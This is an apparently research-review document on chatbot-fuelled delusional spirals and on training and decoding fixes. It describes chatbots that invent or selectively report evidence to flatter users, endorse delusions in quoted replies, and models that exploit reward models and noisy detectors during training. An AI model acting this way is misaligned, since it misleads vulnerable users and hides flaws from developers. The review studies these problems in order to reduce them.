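| Main character | Someone else | The user | Probably more |
| Next event | The author decides it | The user and the chatbot write it in turn | Unclear |
| Objections | The text cannot answer them | The chatbot answers them | Less while the user objects, perhaps more after a good answer |
| Length | Minutes or hours in most experiments | Days to months | Unclear |
| Offered as | Fact or fiction | Fact, from a known AI | Less |

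### The user as hero and co-writer

Stories often remind readers of their own lives, and Green and Appel describe proposals that these memories strengthen a story's effect when they fit the plot. A story about the user has this advantage from the start. But readers also become involved by identifying with a character, which means they briefly lose awareness of themselves and take on the character's perspective and goals. A user who is the hero has no other person's perspective to take on.

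The chatbot can be a character too. Green and Appel use the term "parasocial relationship" for a lasting sense of friendship with a character or media figure. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* accused the chatbot of lying, then told it that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Someone this attached might drop an objection out of loyalty, without being absorbed in any plot.

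The closest experiments on stories about oneself are the two in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which had 1,007 and 894 participants. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites, while an AI system suggested the next few words. Others read an expert-written story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

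The risk felt closer to the co-writers than to readers of the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The co-writers' views on policy were also more favourable, by 0.16 and 0.54. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that absorption explained little of this. When they analysed both experiments together, closeness alone accounted for 0.15 standard deviations of the change in views, closeness acting through absorption accounted for 0.05, and absorption without closeness contributed nothing.

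That analysis assumes that closeness comes before absorption, though the researchers measured both after the task. If absorption instead made the risk feel close, absorption's share of the effect would be larger. The participants also knew the scenario was hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that a story about the user may persuade mainly by seeming relevant.

Writing a story with a chatbot could make the user more or less absorbed in it. *Interactive narratives* (2014) names greater user control and a looser structure as the main differences between interactive and ordinary stories. Control may draw people in, but having to decide what to type can break their absorption, and a loose plot may build less suspense. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, people's views on policy had almost no correlation with their sense of control over the story (0.04) or with the amount of AI text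 they accepted.

### Objections, time and claims of fact

A chatbot can withdraw or explain away an unconvincing detail in its story, whereas a printed story stays as it is. Typing an objection takes the user's attention off the plot, so theory predicts that they will be less absorbed at that moment. A convincing answer might then resolve the objection and let them become absorbed again.

People readily notice false details about themselves. An early version of Ashkinaze and colleagues' system completed sentences with emotions that users did not feel, and users complained so often that the researchers barred it from describing feelings. In the satellite experiment, two participants noticed invented details, such as a call to an aunt who had died. Most users have no comparable knowledge for checking a claim about encryption.

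Objecting to a story did not always stop it from persuading people. Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet views changed more there than in the science-funding experiment, where such complaints were less common. This compares two groups, so the people who complained may not be the ones who changed their minds.

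Theories of absorption barely cover stories that last for weeks. Green and Appel describe how, after a story finishes, people keep imagining its world and alternative endings. A chatbot user can type those thoughts in and get the next episode at once. But long use also gives sleep, work and sceptical relatives more chances to interrupt the story.

Readers' responses to fact and fiction labels, described earlier, suggest that presenting a story as fact makes little difference to absorption. Knowing that the story came from an AI may matter more. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) compared human stories with ChatGPT's versions of them in three experiments. Readers who were told that an AI had written a story were less absorbed, counterargued more and agreed less with its message. On this evidence, people who know they are talking to a chatbot should be harder to absorb.

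ChatGPT's versions of the stories drew less counterarguing than the human ones in two experiments and about the same amount in the third. They were never more absorbing, and in one experiment they were less so. Readers can therefore object less to a story without being more absorbed in it. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent, logical writing makes its stories seem true to life. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that AI writes consistent and coherent stories but is still weaker than people at writing engaging ones.

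*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that conspiracist fiction did not persuade its audience, and suggests that a story may also need strong arguments to convince people who doubt its claims. Novels seldom include them, but a chatbot can produce an argument whenever the user asks.

### What experiments on chat have measured

Searches of the research literature found no experiment that measured absorption or counted objections during open-ended conversation with a chatbot. Premise 5 therefore has no direct test, and the nearest studies measure something else.

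Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, gave 43 people the same five arguments for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text game. The game made the player the protagonist of a story and accepted free-form replies, so it resembled an escalating chat more than the ordinary chatbot did. Participants rated how convincing the arguments were on a scale of 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.08 for the chatbot, 3.92 for the essay and 3.38 for the game. After the chatbot, 79% said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% after the essay and 14% after the game.

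The game should have been more persuasive than it was if being the hero of a story made a chat persuasive. But each group had only 14 or 15 people, players found the game harder to follow, and in the example Alavi and colleagues print, the player takes the role of a city adviser called Alex rather than playing herself. The study measured engagement but not absorption. Engagement was similar for the chatbot (4.14) and the game (4.00), which suggests engagement was not enough to make the arguments convincing.

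*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people were more likely to be persuaded by an AI agent if they thought it was more engaging, more persuasive or better at playing its role. These are correlations, and an agent can be engaging without telling a story.

### How a rational user can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* offers a rival explanation in which the user never stops thinking critically. It simulates a user who wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts with no leaning either way. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps.

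1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
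4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received 12 more reports for it than against it. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The loop can start by chance. If she happens to voice the false view first and the chatbot supports it, her confidence in it rises from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice it again and get more support. The chatbot only supports what she has just said and has no aim of convincing her of anything.

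The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from π = 0 to π = 1. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users ended in one. A chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion also caused spirals, but fewer at every level. Made-up claims therefore cause some spirals on their own, and fitting them to the user's opinion causes more.

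The simulated user loses her doubt because she treats the chatbot as an impartial source, not because she is inattentive. She weighs every report as she should if the chatbot were impartial, but its reports depend on her own opinions, so they partly repeat what she already believes.

### Why truthfulness and warnings help only in part

The researchers next limited the chatbot to true reports, from which it chose the one that best supported the user. Spirals became less common but did not stop.

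In the model, each of two pieces of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If the user states the false view, a chatbot that always flatters but cannot invent evidence can find a true report that supports her unless both pieces point to the truth, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore receives support 64% of the time, compared with 100% from a chatbot that can invent evidence and 40% from an impartial one. If she states the true view, she receives a report against it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

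If she is undecided, these rates average 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so she will tend to move towards the truth. But the more confident she is in the falsehood, the more often she voices it. Above about 71% confidence, more than half of the reports support the falsehood, and true statements push her further from the truth. A few early reports that happen to support the falsehood can take her past that point.

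In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was while judging the claim. This made spirals much rarer, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, spirals became less frequent because constant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot that flatters in a third of its replies is more dangerous to a warned user than one that flatters constantly, because it is worth listening to on the whole and she can't tell from any single reply whether it is honest. A user who detects heavy flattery discounts nearly everything the chatbot says, so she learns little about the question.

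Combining the two remedies did not end the spirals either. A flattering chatbot that said only true things misled warned users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because flattery is harder to notice when the chatbot only chooses which truths to mention.

The paper compares its warned users with two real ones. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

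The model cannot represent rising stakes, because its user considers one fixed claim. A flattering chatbot in the model also encourages the user's doubts by supporting her when she voices the true view, whereas ChatGPT argued against Brooks's doubts when he wondered whether he was deluded. To describe his case, the model would need a chatbot that also defends what it has already said, as chatbots' self-influence in real logs suggests they do.

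### Accounts of mutual reinforcement

Other researchers emphasize the exchange between user and chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, compare it to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In their account, the chatbot validates a belief, the user grows more confident and more attached to the chatbot, and the user's next message expresses the strengthened belief, which shapes the next reply. As the attachment grows, the user may spend less time with people who would object to the belief.

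An illustrative simulation of the feedback loop between user and chatbot used 300 conversations about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. GPT-4o-mini played both the worker, with varying degrees of paranoia, and the chatbot. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user.

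Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the influence on the user provides little evidence about people, because a language model played the user. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six conversational styles, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation does show that the chatbot's model adapted to a paranoid speaker.

Their account gives attachment a large role, but they also cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious. People may defer to a chatbot more as an expert than as a companion.

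Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, accept folie à deux only as a metaphor. In the usual condition, a dominant person passes an existing delusion to someone else, whereas a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to pass on. They propose an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have lived through one, with three components:

- linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's words and sentence patterns;
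- hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds new content from the user's own ideas and history;
- sycophancy.

Hyperpersonalised generation most closely resembles the continuations in premise 1, which incorporate the user. In one case, a man asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. A chatbot that merely agreed with him would have confirmed that the receipt was suspicious, but it would not have supplied the plot.

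Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis and note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Their account also fits either explanation of lost doubt. An absorbed user might fail to question the receipt, while a misled one might question it and take the chatbot's detailed reading as an answer. The chat-log estimate of chatbots' influence on users, described earlier, has the same limitation because it concerns what people wrote, not how they came to believe it.

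### What affected users describe

Interviews can reveal more about a user's state of mind, at least as the user remembers it. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on complex topics. Strong validation sometimes led them to see the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". Some participants contacted outsiders or sought patents, as Brooks did.

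The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, quotes more of what participants said. One described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special", and another called the experience a shortcut to being remembered, seen and discovered. Several topics, including cryptography and quantum physics, are too specialised for most people to check an answer. Participants also rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families.

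The accounts give some support to both absorption and reasoning from a bad source. A person who sees himself as a saviour has a part in a story, and rejecting a relative's concern could be a sign of absorption. Trusting the chatbot as an intellectual authority is closer to reasoning from a bad source, and someone who does so will also give less weight to a sceptical relative. One participant said, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral", which suggests that the participant still had doubts but took them to the chatbot.

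The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The interviewers recruited participants from an online community for people with such experiences, which limits the sample as it did in the chat-log study. People who have since changed their minds may also remember more or less doubt than they felt at the time.

### Lack of expertise and prior vulnerability

A user may raise few good objections simply because they do not know any. Brooks could ask whether his theory was real, but he could not find the flaw in it or easily judge the replies. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations raised users' confidence in an AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

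In Ashkinaze and colleagues' science-funding experiment, co-writing changed the views of people unfamiliar with the subject by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among people who were more familiar with it, the difference was close to zero. The evidence was weaker in the satellite experiment, and policy views are not the same as beliefs about facts. Ignorance also cannot be the whole explanation, because most people know little about cryptography and never come to believe that they have broken it.

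Illness and lack of sleep can weaken doubt without absorption in a story. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Loss of insight, a clinical term for being unable to recognise that one's beliefs may be a symptom, appeared in 40.5% of the reports, and loss of sleep in 15.7%. Among the 102 cases with signs of delusion, 46.1% involved a belief that the AI was conscious and 15.7% a supposed scientific discovery.

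Such reports cannot show what came first, and with so many users, some cases are certain to be coincidences. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than half a million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. Many of them would presumably have shown those signs without a chatbot.

Clinicians distinguish between chatbots that worsen an existing illness and chatbots that seem to trigger new symptoms in healthy people. In the published case of new-onset psychosis that Augustin and colleagues describe, the patient relapsed after stopping antipsychotic medication and returning to a chatbot, so even this well-documented case has two plausible causes. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Chancellor argues that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological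 conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

Vulnerability could also work through either mechanism. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Such a person might become certain after only a few of the selected reports in the Bayesian model, without being more absorbed than anyone else.

### How to tell the accounts apart

If absorption explains the loss of doubt, users should raise fewer objections. If selected evidence misleads them, they should still raise objections but give too much weight to the answers. Brooks asked more than 50 questions, and he quickly changed his mind after Gemini gave a sceptical answer, while he was still deep in the story. Both facts fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

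Fifty questions do not rule out absorption, though. They came to fewer than three a day, and a less absorbed man might have asked many more. They were also often requests for reassurance. "Is this real?" expresses doubt but gives no reason for it, unlike "How can it break a 1024-bit key if it fails on a 64-bit one?" Absorption might suppress such reasons and leave the general worry intact, but so might a lack of expertise.

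Brooks may also be unusual. According to Augustin and colleagues, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier found that users with distorted beliefs often sought validation but rarely used the chatbot to test those beliefs against reality. This would be expected if absorption had weakened their doubt, but people who are already convinced have little reason to test their beliefs, however they became convinced.

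The simulated user in the Bayesian model voices fewer doubts as her confidence rises, even though she is never absorbed. A falling number of objections is therefore weak evidence of absorption on its own. The order of events is more informative. If absorption explains the lost doubt, objections should become rarer before belief strengthens. If the chatbot's answers are misleading the user's reasoning instead, belief should strengthen after each answer, and objections should become rarer as a result.

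Researchers could look for this order in an experiment with a harmless false claim, such as a hidden pattern in a set of invented numbers. Half of the participants would discuss the claim with a chatbot in a story that made them its discoverer, and the other half would discuss it in plain analysis. Within each half, the chatbot would answer some participants' objections with only evidence that supported the claim, and would give the others balanced evidence. The researchers would tell all participants the truth at the end.

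An experiment on absorption could borrow methods from earlier chatbot studies. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019), participants chose "agree" or "disagree" after each argument about eating meat, and the chatbot asked those who disagreed why. Using the same buttons and asking for a confidence rating after every reply would show whether participants' objections or beliefs changed first. Some participants should also note their doubts privately, since a user who says nothing may still be sceptical. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, compares a three-round dialogue with a single personalised message. Adding a single-message group to the absorption experiment would show how much the loss of doubt depends on the chatbot's answers to objections.

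If absorption matters, people given the story format should raise fewer objections than people given the plain analysis, whichever evidence they receive. If misled reasoning matters more, people should raise about as many objections in both formats at first, and those who receive selected evidence should end up more convinced in either format. Both effects could also occur together, with the story reducing how often people object and the selected evidence settling the objections they still raise.

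## Changes to training and decoding

Both explanations of why users stop doubting start from what the chatbot writes, so a model that escalated less should help whichever is right. Developers can try to train such a model by changing the reward or the training examples. They can also leave the model unchanged and change how software picks each reply, or how much of the conversation the model receives.

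### A penalty on escalating replies

If the reward favours escalation, the most direct correction is to subtract something from the score of every escalating reply. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty of this kind for agreement with a user's false belief. The aim is that training should not make agreement more common than it was in the starting model. Many trained models would meet that condition, including one that had learned nothing, so Shapira and colleagues look for the one closest to what ordinary preference optimisation would have produced. They prove that only one such model exists. Developers can get it by training as usual on a corrected reward:

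corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. The size of the penalty is:

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies ÷ average weight of correcting replies)

As before, a reply's weight is exp(β × r), where β is the pressure to raise the reward. If the penalty formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because in that case training already makes agreement rarer.

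The same formula works if A marks escalating replies. In the earlier worked example, escalating replies had a reward of 1.0 and plain ones 0.5, and training at β = 2 raised the escalating share from 30% to 54%. The average weights are 7.39 and 2.72 respectively. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1, so λ is 0.5. This penalty lowers the reward of escalating replies to 0.5, the same as plain ones, and returns their share to 30%. Getting below the starting model's rate takes a larger penalty. For example, a penalty of 1.0 would cut the share to about 14%.

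The penalty lowers the reward of every escalating reply by the same amount, so it can restore the rate of escalation without restoring the original mix of escalating replies. In the earlier example, plain replies have a reward of 1.0, nine in ten escalating replies have 0.5, and the rest, which are gripping, have 3.0. At β = 2, the formula gives a penalty of 0.88, which returns the escalating share to its original 30%. But gripping replies, which were a tenth of the escalating ones before training, now make up 94% of them.

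Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. A single penalty may work poorly for escalation if the reward tilt changes as a conversation grows. Suppose the tilt is zero in the first few messages and 1.0 after two hundred, and the starting share is 30% at both points. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 and β = 2, training would reduce escalation to 14% early in the conversation but raise it to 54% later, when it does the most damage.

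All of this is theory. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty.

### Detectors, evasion and wanted fiction

During training, a detector has to compute A for every reply. It could be a language model acting as judge, a small classifier, or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* warns that any such detector will be noisy, since agreement is often implicit and neutrality can look like soft endorsement. Escalation is probably harder to detect, because a detector would have to compare the claims with the evidence across the whole conversation. The two human graders in the Princeton audit agreed only moderately about escalation.

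Training also teaches a model to exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector in the worked example misses one escalating reply in five, and the penalty is 0.5.

| β | Escalating share, no penalty | Perfect detector | Detector that misses one in five | Undetected replies as a share of escalating ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 30% | 33% | 29% |
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 37% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 49% | 65% |

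The undetected replies keep their full reward, so training makes them more common. At β = 4, the detector misses most of the remaining escalation, so a developer who measured progress with that same detector would think the problem was well under control.

An experiment on other habits suggests that this happens in practice. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories. With a reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and nearly all of the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

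The researchers then added penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second language model searched 32 recent replies for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and added at most one habit to a list. A judge checked each reply against the list and took off 0.5 points for every habit it found. The table gives scores on quality tests that were not used in training.

| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: late in training | Stories: best | Stories: late in training |
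|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Penalties can improve creative writing, as they did here. But the researchers were not trying to make the stories less dramatic, so the result is only weak evidence of how a penalty with that aim would affect the writing.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that trained it to reject the habits they had found. When they retrained the chat model, the reward still rose while quality fell, and the new habits were mostly different. A fixed escalation detector would probably become outdated in the same way. Their changing list is a better defence, but it only catches habits that already appear in the replies, and a slow rise in stakes over two hundred messages is much harder to spot than an opening "Okay".

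Fiction that the user wants needs an exemption. The agreement penalty already has one, since it applies only when the user's message implies something false. For escalation, the natural rule is to exempt stories the user has asked for. But a model can treat almost anything as a story, as Qwen did with real delusional conversations in the replay tests.

A safer exemption would depend on what the user requested and would end whenever the user sincerely asked whether the story was true. The model could then still write a novelist's villain who threatens the world's banks, but a reply that claimed the threat was real would lose points. Someone would still have to judge which questions are sincere, and people who drift from fiction into belief don't say that they have.

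### Who rates, and how much they read

A penalty leaves the preference data unchanged. Developers could instead collect different data, for instance from raters who did not write the prompt. If the untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right, this would weaken the bias towards agreement. But these raters know less about what the user needed and may dislike warmth or private jokes that suited the user.

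Another proposal is to reward whole conversations. Baldo and colleagues tested a version of this in counselling. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the average score became the reward for all of them. Because that context included the model's own earlier replies, repetition might have lowered the reward. Much as with single replies, quality rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding the changing penalties kept quality high.

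This is evidence against the idea that longer training conversations are enough. It is weaker evidence against conversation-level rewards in general, because the researchers averaged scores for individual replies and didn't judge where the conversation ended up. A reward aimed at escalation could compare the largest claim at the end of forty messages with the evidence gathered by then. But a single score for forty messages wouldn't show which reply went wrong, so training would take many more conversations.

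Developers could also write training examples in which the assistant breaks off a story late in a conversation. After thirty messages about a discovery, for example, it would say that nobody has tested anything and propose a test. If models use a conversation partly as evidence about what kind of text comes next, such examples would teach them that a sober reply can follow a long story. Aquilina and colleagues offer their matched conversations as possible material of this kind, though they did not train a model on them. They also suggest that models need examples in which the assistant comforts a distressed person without endorsing the delusion.

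*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an attempt by Wei and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by training on artificial examples. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on the kind of survey question used in training, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about politics or philosophy. Training examples about encryption might likewise fail to help a user who believes the chatbot is a soulmate. The training set would also need stories that the model rightly continues to the end, or the model might learn to interrupt anyone writing a long story.

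### Choosing among finished replies

A program can also leave the model's weights unchanged, sample several replies, and use an escalation score to help choose one. Papadatos and Freedman did this for sycophancy. They trained a probe on the internal activity of a reward model to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Another model wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the program kept the one with the highest corrected reward.

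The test used 300 poems. The model commented on each poem three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user claimed to like it, and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A sycophantic model praises the poem more in the second case and less in the third. As the program chose from more replies, this gap widened with the ordinary reward and narrowed with the corrected one. The result supports the idea behind the agreement penalty, but only for one narrow kind of sycophancy. The researchers left the penalty's effect on quality to later work, and they note that probes can be brittle.

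Re-ranking would become less effective against escalation as more of the possible replies escalate, which is when developers need it most. With a perfect detector that always picks a plain reply if one is drawn, re-ranking would fail only when every draw escalates. When 30% of possible replies escalate, the chance of this with four draws is under 1%. Deep in a story, when 95% of possible replies escalate, the chance is 81% with four draws and still 19% with 32. Drawing 32 replies also takes roughly 32 times the computation of drawing one.

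How much warmth replies lose depends on how the score is designed. A well-designed score would mark down "they are watching you because you are right" but not "that sounds frightening". In fiction, the program would tend to choose the flattest version of each scene unless an operator switched it off.

### Steering the model's internal activity

A language model processes each token through a series of layers as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering means adding to these numbers or limiting them while the model writes, which can change its behaviour without retraining. It has had mixed results on sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman cite experiments on two Llama models in which subtracting a "sycophancy direction" reduced sycophancy as intended, but adding it also reduced sycophancy.

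Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in models' activations that tracks how far a model is behaving as its usual helpful assistant. They had three open models answer the same questions both as the assistant and in 275 other roles, then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant. Roles such as consultant and evaluator lie towards the assistant's end of this axis, while roles such as bard, ghost and prophet lie towards the other end. When the researchers shifted the activations far enough away from the assistant's end, some models began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

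Models also moved along the axis unprompted. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to the assistant's end during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the AI's own nature, a common subject in delusional spirals.

To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used what they call activation capping:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

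Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis, h·v measures how assistant-like the activations are, and τ is the lowest h·v allowed. If v has a length of 1 and τ is 5, the formula leaves the activations unchanged when h·v is 7, but when h·v is 3 it moves them along the axis until h·v reaches 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the h·v values they had recorded, and applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

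Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona and then asked for something harmful. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate the benefit.

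The evidence on delusions is a single conversation. A simulated user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious, and mentioned having worried relatives. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This is encouraging, but one conversation can't show how often the cap would work.

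The cap might not have helped Allan Brooks. His chatbot behaved like a keen research partner rather than a prophet, writing code and offering to draft patents, and "researcher" and "analyst" are roles close to the assistant's end. A model could endorse a false discovery in a professional tone without triggering the cap.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that a chatbot's own momentum carries a story forward. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and practical questions moved it back. In one case, Qwen had been playing a criminal information broker, but after several ordinary requests for explanations, it refused the next harmful question about half the time. However, the latest message itself reflects the conversation so far, and a position on this axis is not the same as believing a story.

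Capping seems to preserve warmth. In another case study, the capped model still comforted a lonely user while encouraging contact with other people. Capping might make models worse at writing fiction, however, and none of the four tests measured creative writing. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant, and "dramatic" is one of the traits at the far end.

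### Telling the model that a conversation is going wrong

*AI Psychosis*, a study from March 2026, tested a simpler signal. The researchers built simulated users from real Reddit users' posts. One group of 1,166 people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. A comparison group had posted in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small GPT-5 model imitated each person based on five of their posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, an 8-billion-parameter Llama or an 8-billion-parameter Qwen.

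A classifier trained to distinguish posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In a further run, the chatbot's prompt included the score of the user's latest message. The table gives the average change in the score per turn.

| Chatbot | Comparison users | Users from the paranoia and unreality forums | The same users, with the score in the prompt |
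|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.013 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama 8B | −0.014 | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen 8B | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.017 |

The rise turned into a fall for all three models. Without the score, chatbots tended to elaborate on what the user had said, but with it they became more careful and steered towards neutral clarification. The strongest increases had come from talk about whether reality is fake, where chatbots said, for example, that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. The figures for the comparison users are approximate because the study gives slightly different values in different places.

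The reversal is large and the method needs no retraining, but the score measures words rather than belief, so a chatbot that changes the subject will lower it. Two people who read 100 of the conversations mostly agreed with the score about which ones had calmed down. This gives the score some support, though the "user" in those conversations was a language model. The study did not test the warning on the comparison users, so it does not show how often the score would make a chatbot needlessly guarded with people who were well.

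Novelists might be among them, since one of the themes in which the score rose consisted of words such as "scene", "story" and "character". An operator who used such a score would also be guessing every user's state of mind, which raises questions of privacy and consent.

The warning probably works only as well as the detector it relies on. When Aquilina and colleagues had chatbots look for delusions themselves, the models scored from 0.33 to 0.87 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, where a perfect detector scores 1.

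### Mixing, editing and dropping the history

Since the story exists in the model's input, software could also reduce the weight of that input. One way is to run the model twice for every token, once with the story so far and once without it, and combine the raw scores before turning them into probabilities:

mixed score = w × (score with the history) + (1 − w) × (score without the history)

At w = 1 the model behaves as usual, and at w = 0 it ignores the history. Suppose a user asks whether a discovery is real, and the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 95% with the history and 2% without it. Mixing gives 77% at w = 0.75, 38% at w = 0.5 and 10% at w = 0.25.

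This is a proposal that none of the experiments on delusional conversations described so far has tested. It would roughly double the computation needed for each reply and damage any reply that needs the history. If a user writes that "the second one" isn't working, the run without the history has no information about what that means. In a long novel, the same run would keep raising the probability of a different name for the heroine. A program could use a low w only when the user asks whether something is true, but it would have to detect those questions.

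Removing some of the history may require fewer resources. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in real conversations on everyday subjects, including creative writing, and used GPT-5 to judge quality.

| What the model received besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages, with each reply cut to one sentence | Often as good or better |
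| The last exchange only | Often as good |
| User's messages only | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The loss of continuity is therefore smaller than one might expect, as long as some of the conversation remains, partly because 36.4% of the users' follow-up messages made sense on their own. But what remains may be enough to continue a delusional story. An adequate one-sentence summary could be "The assistant confirmed that the user had broken the encryption." The last exchange contains the latest grand claim, and the user's own messages contain the story once the user believes it.

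Software might do better to remove particular replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues took conversations in which users had revealed a task, such as a coding or mathematics problem, piece by piece. They replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, scores rose by an average of 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. In a smaller sample, the gain was 6.9 points, and 6.8 when they repeated the word until the history had its original length, so shortening alone does not explain the gain.

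The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of those improvements could be luck, since each conversation had about six attempts. On average, more than half of the replacements changed nothing. This suggests that a few replies cause much of the harm. Whether this holds for stories is unknown, and a program would have to find the harmful reply there without the answer key these tasks provide.

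A complete reset is the crudest option. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 became more likely to endorse delusions as histories from real spirals grew longer, and a new conversation removes all of that text. Memory also has to be off, because the earlier findings on personalisation suggest that a short profile can bring the story back. This is a serious loss for someone with a half-finished novel or months of notes on an illness, and someone attached to the chatbot as a companion may feel bereaved. A reset that the user chooses, or one that applies only to questions of fact, would do less harm.

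Asking a fresh model has the advantage of leaving the original conversation unchanged. This can work, as Gemini's second answer to Brooks shows, but it can easily fail if the user tells the fresh model the same story, as happened with Gemini's first answer. A chat service could run this check itself by sending only the claim and the evidence to a model, without the conversation history, and showing the user its verdict.

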